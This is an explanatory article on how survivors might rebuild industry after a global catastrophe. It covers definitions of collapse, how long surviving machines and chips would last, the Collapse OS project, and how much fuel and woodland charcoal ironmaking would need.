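# Rebuilding industry after a global catastrophe: the knowledge, tools, materials and people it would take

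## What collapse and recovery mean, and what survivors start with

Research on recovery from global catastrophe asks whether survivors could rebuild the world's industry after a disaster stopped it. It is a small part of the study of global catastrophic risk, which covers nuclear war, extreme pandemics and other events that could kill a large share of humanity. An industrial base consists of the energy supply, materials, machines and skilled people that together can make and replace each other. The practical question is which missing part would stop survivors from rebuilding. Survivors can make up for some losses with the parts that remain, as when a village with a forge replaces a broken plough. Other losses leave everything else idle, and it is not obvious in advance which losses those are.

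### Collapse, and four levels of recovery

Definitions of collapse differ on what a society has to lose. The EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, counts any drastic and prolonged fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across nearly the whole world. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, object to using complexity as the measure because the breakup of colonial empires in the mid-20th century would then count as a collapse, even though most people would celebrate it. The paper instead defines collapse as a hard-to-reverse loss of the collective capacity to meet most people's basic needs. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, defines it as nearly all of the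 world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, effective government) producing little or nothing for more than six months.

For rebuilding industry, the useful definition of collapse is a lasting loss of the capacity to run industry, trade and large institutions, with many people still alive. None of the definitions above quite fits. By Steel and colleagues' definition, for example, a region that had lost all its industry would not have collapsed if its farmers could still meet people's basic needs.

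Recovery then means regaining a named level of technology. Four levels cover the range, each with a product that marks it:

- Basic industry, meaning iron, steam and simple chemicals: a steam-driven pump.
- Electrical industry, as it stood in about 1900: an electric motor.
- Early microchips, about 1970: a pocket calculator.
- Present-day manufacturing: a smartphone.

People have an industry if they can make its product, not just if they have the product. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from scavenged car alternators, according to Rodriguez (2022), *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, an older draft that she posted with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Those civilians had electricity but no electrical industry, because the alternators came from someone else's factory.

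Researchers often don't state which level of recovery they mean, and critics within the field have complained about this. "Recovery" has meant restarting industry, matching today's technology, and regaining a space programme. Rodriguez's draft moves between "current levels of technology", which would include smartphones, and re-industrialisation, which could mean only steam pumps. Jehn (2024) states in *How long until recovery after collapse?* that the time needed depends on the starting level, the extent of the loss and the level survivors aim for. But the last of his three historical stages runs from pre-industrial society to the present day, so it contains all four levels. For Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recovery need not reproduce today's technology at all, so long as people keep or restore enough capacity for a viable future, which leaves open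 how much capacity is enough.

"Recovery" can mean much less than regaining lost technology. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates a thousand years of collapse and recovery with three main settings: the share of technological capacity that survives a collapse, the delay before society restarts, and the share of its original resources that it then gets back. In the "Wild West" scenario, the baseline values are 30%, 70 years and 10%. At that scenario's rate of use, a tenth of the original resources lasts about 47 years, so the society runs out again long before it regains the technology it lost. Those 47 years still count as active. That may be reasonable in a paper partly about whether distant civilisations are detectable, but it doesn't show whether anyone can make a motor. Blanco and colleagues also state that the settings are assumptions.

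Whether survivors could rebuild industry depends on the level of industry in question. There is some reason for optimism about basic industry. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same, although they all had a working society to grow their food, which is a large caveat. No comparable demonstration exists for present-day manufacturing. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* (A Happier World, 2023), a video script based on a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, concludes that survivors would re-industrialise but that a return to today's position could take centuries. These two claims are compatible only because they concern different levels of industry.

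The literature on collapse and recovery is small. The usual early references are Joseph Tainter (1988) and Robin Hanson (2008), followed by Nick Beckstead (2014), Lewis Dartnell (2014), Karim Jebari (2019), David Denkenberger and Jeffrey Ladish (2019), Rodriguez (2020 and 2022), MacAskill (2022), Haydn Belfield (2023) and Jehn (2024).

### Three starting points

What survivors would lack depends first on the kind of catastrophe. Three cases differ enough to consider separately: a pandemic that leaves buildings intact, a nuclear war followed by crop failure, and a lasting loss of electricity that leaves people and machines unharmed.

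| Starting point | People | Equipment | Climate | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 4 billion left if half die; 80 million if 99% die | Intact, much of it idle | Unchanged | Shrinks or stops as workers die or stay home |
| Nuclear war with crop failure | 800 million left if 90% die, then further deaths from hunger | Heavy damage in some regions, little in others | Severe cooling, for up to a decade | Food trade fails as harvests fall in the main exporting countries |
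| Lasting loss of electricity | Nearly everyone alive at first | Intact but without power; some electronics burnt out | Unchanged | Shrinks with fuel, ports and communications |

A pandemic may have to be extreme before survivors would need to rebuild industry. Rodriguez considers one that kills half of humanity and damages nothing else, and she doubts that it would bring down critical systems everywhere. Four billion people would remain, with roads, bridges and power lines intact, and most of the experts she spoke to agreed that some regions would keep running. Dartnell is among those who disagree, and he thinks collapse is likely at that death toll or even a lower one. The dissenters argue that industries draw their inputs from all over the world, and that systems tuned for efficiency cope badly with large shocks. One expert told Rodriguez of a hypothesis that the economy would fail once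 40% of people had died or stopped working, but she could find no written source for it. There is little doubt about collapse if 99% of people die. A Happier World's scenario leaves 80 million survivors, as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. They would be surrounded by modern machines and tools, but few of them would know how to run them. The script suggests that some engineers and chemists would probably survive, but it is less clear whether they could reach one another.

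Nuclear war destroys equipment and cuts food supplies at the same time. In Rodriguez's second case, 90% of people die, leaving 800 million survivors, infrastructure suffers major damage and the climate cools sharply. She estimates that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of the survivors could then feed themselves, first from leftover stocks and later from farming and fishing. This range makes the case hard to plan for, because it covers everything from scattered small groups to a population the size of a continent's. Geography explains part of the range. A nuclear winter could end farming across much of the Northern Hemisphere but leave parts of the Southern Hemisphere able to grow crops, so the people best placed to rebuild might live far from most of the surviving factories.

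Losing electricity would be the mildest catastrophe at the outset because it would kill nobody immediately. But *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2023) assumes that a worldwide grid failure would stop most industry and machinery. One cause the paper describes is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose gamma rays set off an electromagnetic pulse that overloads electronics. A single explosion could affect the whole contiguous United States. Repair would be slow because manufacturers build large power transformers to order and need 12 to 24 months for each. That wait alone is two to four times the six months in Rodriguez's definition of collapse.

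A solar storm seems unlikely to cause such a loss worldwide. Rivers and Lukasz G. (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, estimate that a once-in-10,000-years storm would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months to years. The estimate assumes that every region holds spares for a third of its transformers, and it covers only failure by overheating, so it could be too low. Even if several times as many people lost power, there would still be working industry nearby to help. Causing a worldwide loss with electromagnetic pulses would take many warheads, and a war that used so many would probably hit cities too. The pure form of this case, with everyone alive and every machine intact, is therefore more useful as a thought experiment than as a forecast.

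*No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, finds that the most straightforward protection is relying little on complex technology and long supply chains. Regions that use little fertiliser and pesticide today should keep roughly their present harvests. Plentiful wood, which can be burnt directly or turned into gas, also helps, as does a stockpile of critical industrial goods, which gives people time to find local substitutes. But the regions that would be best fed under these conditions mostly don't make transformers.

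### Why an industrial base is circular

A transformer factory needs electricity, and so do the works that supply its steel and copper. Similar loops occur throughout industry. A steelworks, for example, needs a furnace lined with firebrick, which stays solid at temperatures that would soften ordinary clay, and a blower to force air through the fuel. The blower's shaft, blades and casing are made of steel, so people who have no steel cannot build the blower they need to make it.

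Historically, people got to steel by starting with something worse. Early smelters drove air into small furnaces with bellows of wood and leather and got small amounts of poor iron, which went into better tools and eventually into better furnaces. Rodriguez's draft describes the same process for pottery and brick. A potter fires clay bricks over wood and builds a basic kiln from them, then fires better bricks in that kiln and builds a sturdier one. Each round of improvement takes time, fuel and the labour of people who must eat while they work. A society that had to go through every round again would repeat much of the history of technology, although it would at least know what it was working towards.

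Salvage, the use of goods, metals and machines left from before the collapse, lets survivors skip some of the steps in rebuilding. A fan from an abandoned building can blow air into a furnace on the first day, if someone finds a way to spin it. Some small parts are especially useful. Rodriguez's example is the lead screw, the long threaded rod that moves a lathe's cutting tool along the work at a steady rate. Cutting an accurate one from scratch is extremely difficult, but a workshop that has one can use it to cut many more. A salvaged microchip can control a machine for as long as it lasts, but it does little to help anyone make another chip. Salvage breaks the circle of needing tools to make tools when the salvaged goods can help produce their own replacements, which seems far more common in basic industry than in microchip production.

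Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that every civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so each later attempt at rebuilding begins from a poorer position. Jehn thinks past extraction both hinders and helps rebuilding, because much of the accessible coal is gone but a great deal of metal is already refined and needs only melting. Rodriguez expects the remaining resources to be enough for one recovery or a few, but is much less sure about many. Salvage therefore seems able to offset depletion at least partly after a single collapse, though the case for this is weaker if rebuilt societies keep collapsing.

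### The grace period

Leftover supplies also give survivors time. Rodriguez estimates that people could live largely on what was left behind for between one and ten years. She calls this the "grace period", an idea she borrows from Dartnell. Her range allows for hoarding and violence, which would reduce the number of people sharing the supplies.

How long stocks last must depend heavily on the starting point. If 99 people in 100 die and the warehouses stand, each survivor has the stocks of a hundred people. If the power fails and everybody lives, each person has only one share, and frozen food spoils within days. The more people survive the initial catastrophe, the sooner food runs out, and the first months would decide how many of them stay alive.

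Supplies help survivors in the long run only if they learn to live without them before they run out. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition as a warning. More than a hundred fit, trained and well-supplied explorers were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died in country where the Inuit lived by hunting. But she estimates that one to two billion people farm for subsistence today and already have the skills they would need. She expects at least tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely after the stocks run out, even if the pandemic she considers did bring down the critical systems. Rebuilding industry would also take up some of the grace period, because time a machinist spends learning to grow potatoes is time not spent repairing lathes or training an apprentice.

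Experienced people would be available for longer than tinned food, but not indefinitely. A toolmaker who was 25 at the collapse could still be teaching 40 years later, but some decades after that nobody would remember a working factory. In her draft, Rodriguez treats this as the point where recovery becomes much harder, because a society could by then have lost much of its technology and perhaps some of its values. Her pessimistic case is a return to hunting and gathering, and her guesses for how long recovery would then take range from a century to tens of thousands of years. By 2022 she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

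Her optimism about this later period rests on surviving objects and books. Descendants would grow up among engines and generators that they could take apart, which the first industrialists never had. However, having an example to look at may not be enough. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures after the Romans and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was standing in Rome the whole time. Medieval builders had no modern library, which could make a great difference. But the generators would be useful to study only if they had not rusted solid by then.

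## How long surviving machines and computers would last

A generator standing idle in a dry building deteriorates very slowly, while the bearings of one that runs every day wear out and its insulation degrades from heat. Flash memory is nearly the opposite, since a drive in regular use can last well over a decade, but one left unused slowly loses its data. Leftover equipment therefore has both a shelf life, which limits what survivors can save for their grandchildren, and a working life, which limits how much use anyone gets from it, and the two can differ by decades.

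### Fuel, rubber, batteries and electrical machines

The lifetimes below are rules of thumb from ordinary engineering practice. Heat, damp and neglect shorten all of them.

| Item | Shelf life | Working life | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | Months to about 2 years | – | Evaporation, gum |
| Diesel | 1 to several years | – | Water, microbes, sludge |
| Tyres and rubber seals | 10 to 15 years | 5 to 10 years | Hardening and cracking |
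| Lead-acid battery | Under a year without charging | 3 to 5 years in a car, up to 20 in a large standby bank | Crystals on the plates |
| Lithium-ion battery | About 10 years, cool and half full | 8 to 15 years | Fading capacity, faulty control circuit |
| Solar panel | Decades | 25 to 40 years | Corroded joints, leaking seals |
| Inverter | 10 to 20 years | 10 to 15 years | Capacitors |
| Large transformer | Decades with dry oil | 30 to 40 years | Paper insulation |
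| Motor or generator | Decades in a dry place | 20 to 50 years with new bearings | Bearings, insulation |

Most vehicles would stop for lack of usable fuel well before their engines wore out. Petrol loses its lightest ingredients to the air and forms a gum that blocks fuel lines. Diesel keeps longer, but water collects in the tank and microbes grow in it. If a tractor's owners found another fuel, their next problem would be cracked hoses and seals. A flat gasket is easy to cut from cork or leather, but a hydraulic cylinder needs a precisely moulded ring. Tyres matter less, because a good smith could make steel wheels like those on early tractors.

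A lead-acid battery discharges itself in storage, and hard crystals of lead sulphate then coat its plates. A small solar panel can keep it charged and prevent most of the damage. Some lead-acid batteries are sold without acid, and these keep for years because the reaction can't start until someone adds it. Lithium-ion batteries store better, but each pack needs an electronic circuit to prevent dangerous overcharging. Survivors might be able to rebuild a lead-acid battery, but they couldn't make the cells or the circuit of a lithium-ion one.

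Solar panels would outlast the equipment around them. A panel that loses 0.5% of its output each year still gives 86% after 30 years, by which time its owner may have worn out two inverters. An inverter turns the panel's direct current into the alternating current of household sockets. Without one, the panel can still charge batteries, heat water and run some motors.

Transformers, motors and generators age mainly because their insulation breaks down, and engineers commonly reckon that every 10 °C rise in temperature halves the insulation's life. A transformer built for a city but feeding one village would run cool, so it could last far longer than 40 years if its oil stayed dry and nobody broke it up for the copper. Motors have even better prospects, because a workshop can take bearings from another machine and a patient person can rewind a burnt-out coil by hand.

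### Hard disks and flash memory

Much better measurements exist for data storage. Backblaze, which rents out online storage, publishes failure records for its hard disks. In its summary for 2025, the company reported that 1.36% of them failed that year. Its article *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares failure rates by age at three dates. In 2013 the rate peaked at 13.73% a year, in disks just over three years old. The peak was 14.24% at nearly eight years in 2021, and 4.25% at a little over ten years in 2025. If 4.25% of the working disks failed each year from new, about half would still work after 16 years.

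Survivors should probably expect worse results than Backblaze's, because the company keeps its disks in steady conditions. It also retires some that still work, so its records include few very old disks. According to the same article, batches of one model can fail together, which is a good reason to keep copies on disks of several makes.

Flash memory, used in solid-state drives, memory cards and phones, stores data as electric charge, which leaks away. The industry standard requires drives in company servers to hold data without power for only three months at 40 °C, according to IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown*. Consumer drives must hold it for a year at 30 °C after they have taken all the writing their makers rate them for, as AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains. A fresh drive holds data much longer, typically up to five years according to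 a manufacturer's data sheet, *Data Retention*. NewMaxx (2026), in *Unpowered SSD data retention test shows promising results after six years*, reported USB sticks with no corrupted data after six years.

None of these figures measures how long a device will keep working. Liu's *16-year-old SATA II SSD survives 1 petabyte of writes* describes an old drive that took 25 times as much writing as its maker had rated it for. A flash drive that has lost all its data may still work, so the practical advice is to power up stored drives regularly and rewrite their data.

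Most modern electronic devices keep their start-up instructions in a small flash chip, which makers typically rate to hold data for 10 to 20 years. The chip stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away, so a computer stored for 40 years could fail to start even if its processor were in perfect condition.

### Electromigration and Black's equation

Processors have no moving parts, but the current that runs through them slowly damages their wiring. In electromigration, moving electrons push metal atoms along a wire. *Invited* (Sapatnekar, 2026), a review of how engineers analyse the problem, describes how atoms drift away from the end where electrons enter, opening a gap that raises the wire's resistance until the circuit stops working. Engineers typically count a single wire as failed when its resistance has risen by 10%. The atoms that pile up at the far end create pressure against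 the drift, and in a short enough wire this pressure stops it, so some wires never fail this way.

Engineers usually estimate a wire's lifetime with Black's equation, which dates from the 1960s:

lifetime = A × j^(−n) × exp(E/kT)

- *Lifetime* is the time by which half of a set of identical wires have failed.
- *A* is a constant that engineers fit to tests of a particular kind of wire.
- *j* is the current density, meaning the current divided by the wire's cross-section.
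- *n* sets how strongly current density matters. Black derived a value of 2, and later work put it between 1 and 2.
- *E* is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to jump out of its place, in electronvolts (eV).
- *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10^(−5) eV per kelvin.
- *T* is the wire's temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.
- *exp* means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

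If E is 0.7 eV, cooling a chip from 105 °C to 65 °C (378 to 338 kelvins) multiplies the lifetime by exp[(0.7/k) × (1/338 − 1/378)], or about 13. A and j cancel out because the wire and current stay the same. If n is 2, also cutting the current density by a fifth multiplies the lifetime by a further 0.8^(−2), or about 1.6, for a total of about 20. If n is 1, the further gain is only 1.25 times. Running a processor at a lower speed and voltage reduces both heat and current, so one change in the settings can bring both gains.

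Chip designers typically aim for a median wire life of ten years, according to *Electromigration-Aware Architecture for Modern Microprocessors* (2020). Twenty times that is 200 years, but this is not a forecast. Laboratories get the constants by running test wires very hot, at high currents, until they fail within hours, and then extrapolate to years. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (2026) checked the extrapolation in simulations of aluminium wires containing 2% copper. Black's equation, fitted to results at 250 to 300 °C, predicted lifetimes at 150 °C that were more than twice as long as they should have been. The activation energy was higher at the test temperatures than at the cooler ones, so the equation overestimated how much cooling extends a wire's life. Another weakness, Sapatnekar points out, is that where wires join,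 the one with less current can fail first, because stress builds up across the whole line.

The processor's transistors also deteriorate. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this happens: their switching voltage drifts, fast-moving charges damage them, and their thin insulating layers eventually break down. These problems are worse at higher temperatures and in smaller transistors.

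If a computer's chips run cool, another part will probably fail first. Fans seize, solder joints crack, clock batteries leak onto circuit boards and capacitors dry out. In the Hacker News discussion *What if humanity forgot how to make CPUs?*, one collector of old computers reports seeing failures from about 10 to 15 years onwards, often because a leaking capacitor or a drifting resistor changes a voltage until something burns out. Someone with a soldering iron and spare parts can fix many of these faults, but spare capacitors also age in storage.

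### LaurieWired's world without new chips

That Hacker News discussion was about a thought experiment that LaurieWired, a Google researcher and reverse engineer, posted in May 2025. It begins on "Z-Day", when the world stops making chips but keeps all those it has. The stages, as TechSpot (2025) and the forum's users relayed them, run as follows:

- Within a year, computer prices soar, cloud companies can't expand, and electromigration begins to wear down the most advanced chips.
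- Over the next few years a black market grows up, and server processors become worth more than gold.
- After 15 years the internet has broken into pieces. Privileged people use private or satellite links.
- After 30 years computing looks like that of the 1970s or 1980s. The elite work on iMac G3s from around 2000, and everyone else makes do with Game Boys, Commodore 64s and Macintosh SEs. People carry data by hand and keep archives on optical discs.

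The rise in prices is easy to believe. The role of electromigration in the first year is harder to believe, because chips are usually designed to last ten years and cooling helps a lot. Owners of expensive chips would also have good reason to run them slowly to make them last.

Data on network switches, the boxes that pass data between computers, also suggest a slower decline than the 15-year stage implies. On a mailing list for network operators, one engineer who ran over a thousand switches reported replacing one or two a month, and mel (2021) replied that this was about normal. That is between 1.2% and 2.4% a year. At a constant rate, 70% to 83% of the switches would still work after 15 years. *Surviving switch failures in cloud datacenters* (Singh, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2021) studied over 180,000 of Microsoft's switches and found a 98% chance that a new one would run for three months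 without interruption. At that rate, about 30% would still work after 15 years even if every interruption were permanent. Most interruptions are not permanent, and half of the failures lasted less than six minutes, according to *Worth Reading* (2021), a network engineer's summary of the study. These estimates are optimistic because failure rates could climb steeply in old switches. Still, if the internet did break up by year 15, switches would probably not be the main reason.

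A sceptic on Hacker News asked where the privileged would find equipment for their private links. LaurieWired answered that a few hundred working systems could keep a backbone going, and that electromigration doesn't affect chips switched off in a closet. This is right about electromigration, because it takes a current to push the atoms in a wire out of place. But it also undermines the 30-year stage, in which ordinary users have only vintage machines left. A 2025 laptop in a closet would be safe from electromigration too, and such laptops far outnumber working Commodore 64s, which would be over 70 years old by then. The laptop's battery and flash memory are greater weaknesses.

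LaurieWired argues that old machines last because their wide wires and large transistors wear slowly, and the thread gives the Motorola 68000, a processor from 1979, a modelled life of over 10,000 years. Another commenter suspected that the figure came from a general model of chips from the 1960s and 1970s, and noted that some chips of that period are notorious for failing early. Scepticism seems right, because 10,000 years is almost 90 million hours, which is very far to extrapolate from short tests. Old chips also have aluminium wiring, which resists electromigration considerably less well than the copper that chipmakers introduced in 1997, according to *Uneven Current Distribution Modeling and Random Walk based Variation Analysis* (2017). Wide wires may more than make up for the poorer metal, but the exact figure hardly matters because a 68000 would almost certainly far outlive its circuit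 board.

Several commenters objected that people would reinvent 1970s chips well within 30 years, which the scenario rules out. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, replied to LaurieWired that much more of the world than people imagine could run on old hardware if programmers made efficiency a priority, though he expected fewer new products. Old hardware could help with rebuilding because survivors would need very little computing power to keep records or control a pump.

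Survivors of a real collapse would lack the electricity and capacitor factories that still exist in LaurieWired's scenario. But if a pandemic killed 99% of people, nine in ten computers could fail and there would still be ten times as many per person as today. Survivors would run short of power, repair skills and, eventually, machines that could still be repaired.

### Collapse OS

Virgil Dupras wrote Collapse OS, an operating system for simple processors, to deal with that last problem. Dupras says its purpose is to preserve the ability to program microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside washing machines, chargers and car parts. Billions of them exist, but most need another computer to load a program into them. The project's rationale, *Why?*, forecasts a collapse of global supply chains before 2030, though the project doesn't depend on that date. The first stage of the aftermath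 would begin when the supply chains break. Collapse OS is designed for the second stage, which would begin decades later, when a community's last modern computer fails.

Collapse OS runs mainly on machines built around the Z80, a 1970s processor with about 9,000 transistors, and also supports the 8086, 6809 and 6502 families. Dupras (2025), in *Collapse OS Documentation*, gives instructions for the Apple IIe, several TRS-80 computers, the TI-84+ calculator and the Sega Master System, a games console with 8 kilobytes of memory. To convert the console, the owner unsolders the memory chip from a game cartridge and fits a socket for a rewritable chip that holds Collapse OS. The console then shows 28 lines of 32 characters on a television, and the user picks letters one at a time with the game controller. Dupras admits that entering text this way is no fun, and the manual's next project is a keyboard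 adapter.

Such a machine can edit text, read memory cards, translate programs into machine code, load them into microcontrollers and write a copy of Collapse OS for another machine. A microcontroller could then stop a battery from overcharging, hold a kiln at a set temperature or log the output of a water turbine. Float valves and mechanical thermostats can do some of these jobs, so microcontrollers would help most where control has to be electronic, as with lithium batteries. The Collapse OS project, which aims to save electronics, also concedes that computing would matter much less in a simpler society.

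Boone, in *Is Collapse OS really a practical proposition?*, doubts that anyone could get that far. Loading Collapse OS into a memory chip takes a device that itself needs a computer, so people would already need a working computer to build one. He also asks why, if a computer running Collapse OS is assumed to have survived, a far more capable Linux workstation or Raspberry Pi would not have survived too.

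Having two stages solves much of this problem. A community could prepare its simple machines during the decades when its laptops still worked, and those machines could then copy the system among themselves. They would have to keep copying it, because rewritable memory chips also lose their charge eventually. A community that waited until its last laptop had stopped working would face the problem Boone describes. A Raspberry Pi would be better while it worked, but it is much harder to repair. The project's author argues that two broken Master Systems can often make one working console, because their parts are few and large enough to solder by hand.

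Boone's other objection, that there is a large gap between running on old computers and running on scavenged parts, is harder to answer, because most of the machines in the manual are complete products. The closest to an exception is a single-board computer by Daniel Marks. Its builder needs a Z80, memory, a matching serial chip and about ten other chips, most of them common types, and the manual suggests old PCs as a source for one of the memory chips. Someone could realistically buy these parts today, but they would be hard to find in a ruined town, where games consoles might be more common than loose Z80s. Most communities would therefore do better to store several complete old machines with a paper copy of the manual. Dupras expects people to print it before their last modern computer fails.

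### What to save for use, for parts and as models

Survivors should first use the things that deteriorate soonest. Petrol, diesel and filled car batteries go bad even if nobody uses them, so stored fuel is best used to collect and move heavy equipment in the first year or two. Motors, generators, transformers, solar panels and hand tools keep for longer and are the items most worth preserving intact, in dry buildings and with any bearings greased. People should also keep a few laptops and a printer, but use them early to print manuals and program microcontrollers, and store the spare laptops with their batteries half charged.

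Equipment with one short-lived component is more useful as a source of parts. A dead inverter still contains power transistors, heat sinks and copper coils. Cars have alternators, bearings, lamps, wire and pumps, and old printers have small motors and straight steel rods. Electronics with parts large enough to solder by hand are more worth storing than phones, whose components are tiny and mostly useless outside the phone. After the useful parts are removed, the rest can be used as scrap metal.

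A machine is useful as a model to copy only if survivors could make it with the industry they have or will soon have. Hand pumps, lead-acid batteries, small transformers and simple electric motors qualify, since a person can take one apart, measure it and see how it works. A modern processor would be a poor model because its structure is invisible without a powerful microscope and nobody could reproduce it. The Z80 might be worth keeping for whoever first tries to make chips again. A good model needs to stay complete, ideally beside a second example that someone has cut open. People would be most tempted to strip it when working machines were running out of parts.

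## Fuel, heat and electricity

A stored motor or lathe is useful only if its owners can power it. Small amounts of electricity would be fairly easy to get, because old generators last for decades and any steep stream can turn one. Heat for furnaces and kilns would be harder to get. An ironworks burns tonnes of fuel every day, and most of today's furnaces use coal or gas, which would stop arriving soon after the mines and pipelines shut down.

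### Why heat is harder than electricity

Industry makes most of its basic materials at temperatures far above those of a cooking fire. The iron figures below come from *Collections* (2020), a series on the historian's blog ACOUP, and *The Mini Blast Furnace* (Castro, 2001). The other figures are standard values.

| Material | Temperature needed |
|---|---|
| Lime | About 900 °C |
| Iron | 1,150 °C to melt high-carbon iron, 1,300 to 1,450 °C in a working blast furnace |
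| Glass | 1,100 to 1,300 °C in old wood-fired furnaces, about 1,500 °C in modern ones |
| Cement | About 1,450 °C |
| Steel | 1,500 to 1,600 °C to melt |

People reached the lower end of this range long ago with charcoal and bellows. The harder problem is getting enough good fuel. Wood was by far the largest input to early ironmaking, and few other fuels could replace it. According to ACOUP, dung doesn't seem to burn hot enough for ironworking, and neither does peat unless people first turn it into charcoal.

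Electricity is a poor substitute for fuel in high-temperature work. This is partly because heat strong enough to melt a material tends to destroy the electric heater too, according to Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*. Fire avoids this problem because its fuel is meant to burn. The blog says this explanation may be too simple, and electric arc furnaces do melt steel, using carbon rods that slowly burn away.

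The amount of energy needed is a bigger obstacle. A modern charcoal furnace uses about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, containing roughly 5,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, to make a tonne of iron. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kWh in a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That equals the energy in the charcoal for only about nine tonnes of iron, yet the same electricity could light a village or run the motors in a workshop. Electricity also can't supply the carbon that removes oxygen from iron ore. In the early 20th century, some Scandinavian ironworks heated their ore electrically and needed only about half the usual charcoal, but they had large hydroelectric stations nearby.

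### Dartnell's argument and the Brazilian ironworks

Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, made the best-known argument that a lack of fuel could prevent a second industrial revolution. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), he considered a society without easily reached coal, oil and gas. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

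Dartnell was fairly optimistic about electricity. In passages that appear in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he imagined people connecting generators to windmills and waterwheels, then building dams and wind turbines, and travelling by electric train and tram. They would still need heat to make iron, steel, brick, mortar, cement and glass. Concentrating sunlight with mirrors works well only in sunny places, and he thought it would be difficult to reach the temperature of a blast furnace that way. The remaining option is to burn wood or other plants.

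Growing wood takes land. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), which reprints the end of the essay, gives Dartnell's estimate that an acre of broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's yields four to five tonnes of fuel a year. Fast-growing willow could yield four times as much. Coppiced trees resprout from the stump after cutting, so they can be harvested every 5 to 15 years without replanting. Britain already coppiced its woods before it industrialised, but from the mid-16th century it turned increasingly to coal because a growing population needed the land for food. Dartnell therefore thinks a society without coal would have its best chance in places with large forests and fast streams, such as parts of Scandinavia or Canada.

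He also asks whether anyone would have developed the steam engine without coal, since early engines wasted so much fuel. This seems a bigger problem for a civilisation that never had coal than for survivors of a collapse, who could copy an efficient engine from a book or a museum.

Survivors could make iron without coal by copying Brazil's methods, an example from Dartnell that Lall (2015) describes in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* Companies there grow eucalyptus, turn it into charcoal and use that in blast furnaces to make pig iron, the crude high-carbon iron that steelworks refine. *Sustainable charcoal production in Brazil*, by Nogueira, Coelho and Uhlig, puts the output at about 10 million tonnes a year. Most of the charcoal kilns are simple domes of ordinary brick. Workers fill one with dry wood, light it through a hole in the top and let the wood char at about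 500 °C for a day and two nights, then close every hole and leave the kiln to cool. The whole cycle takes six days, so six kilns can deliver a load of charcoal every day.

Brazil is weaker evidence that the fuel supply can last. Nogueira and colleagues report that 53% of the country's charcoal still came from native forest in 2005, and that charcoal making was clearing an estimated 200,000 hectares a year. Some of the charcoal travelled 1,000 kilometres to the furnaces. Plantations avoid this clearing but can use a lot of water. DW's *Brazil* quotes the deputy mayor of Turmalina, a town in a eucalyptus region, as saying that only 40 of the area's 481 water sources still flowed after 40 years of planting. The industry also relies on diesel lorries and on farms elsewhere to feed its workers.

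### How much land the charcoal would take

If people cut wood only as fast as it regrows, the land they need for ironmaking is:

hectares = tonnes of iron per year × tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron × cubic metres of wood per tonne of charcoal ÷ cubic metres of wood that grow on a hectare each year

According to FAO's *Use of charcoal in blast furnace operations* (1983), making a tonne of pig iron in 18th-century Sweden took over two tonnes of charcoal, made from about 18 cubic metres of wood. The paper gives no growth rate for those forests, but 5 cubic metres per hectare a year is reasonable for ordinary temperate woodland. Its modern example is the Brazilian steel company Belgo-Mineira, which planned to make 500,000 tonnes of iron a year with wood from 136,000 hectares of eucalyptus. Brazilian eucalyptus now grows faster than the company assumed, averaging 34.4 cubic metres per hectare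 a year in 2024, according to Fastmarkets' *Brazilian forestry industry intensifies investment in genetics, R&D, AI*.

| Furnace | Charcoal per tonne of iron | Wood per tonne of charcoal | Yearly growth per hectare | Land for one tonne of iron a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 18th century | 2 t | 9 m³ | 5 m³ | 3.6 ha |
| Belgo-Mineira's plan | 0.7 t | 7 m³ | 18 m³ | 0.27 ha |
| Brazil with 2024 growth | 0.7 t | 6 m³ | 34 m³ | 0.12 ha |

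The Swedish figure may be too low for a complete ironworks. The Historical Metallurgy Society's *The supply of fuel for post-medieval metal industries* estimates that a 17th-century ironmaster in the Weald, in south-east England, needed 4,000 to 5,000 acres (1,600 to 2,000 hectares) of coppice for a furnace and forge. Castro describes an American furnace of 1645 that could make a tonne a day. If a Wealden furnace made the same amount for 200 days a year, the ironworks needed 8 to 10 hectares for each tonne of yearly output. Part of the difference is due to the forge, which also burnt charcoal to turn brittle pig iron into metal a smith could work.

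For Brazil, the middle row looks more realistic than the last. PROFOR, a forestry programme, estimated that the state of Minas Gerais would need about 1.5 million hectares of new plantations to supply its iron mills, which made 5.8 million tonnes in 2005. That is 0.26 hectares per tonne of annual output.

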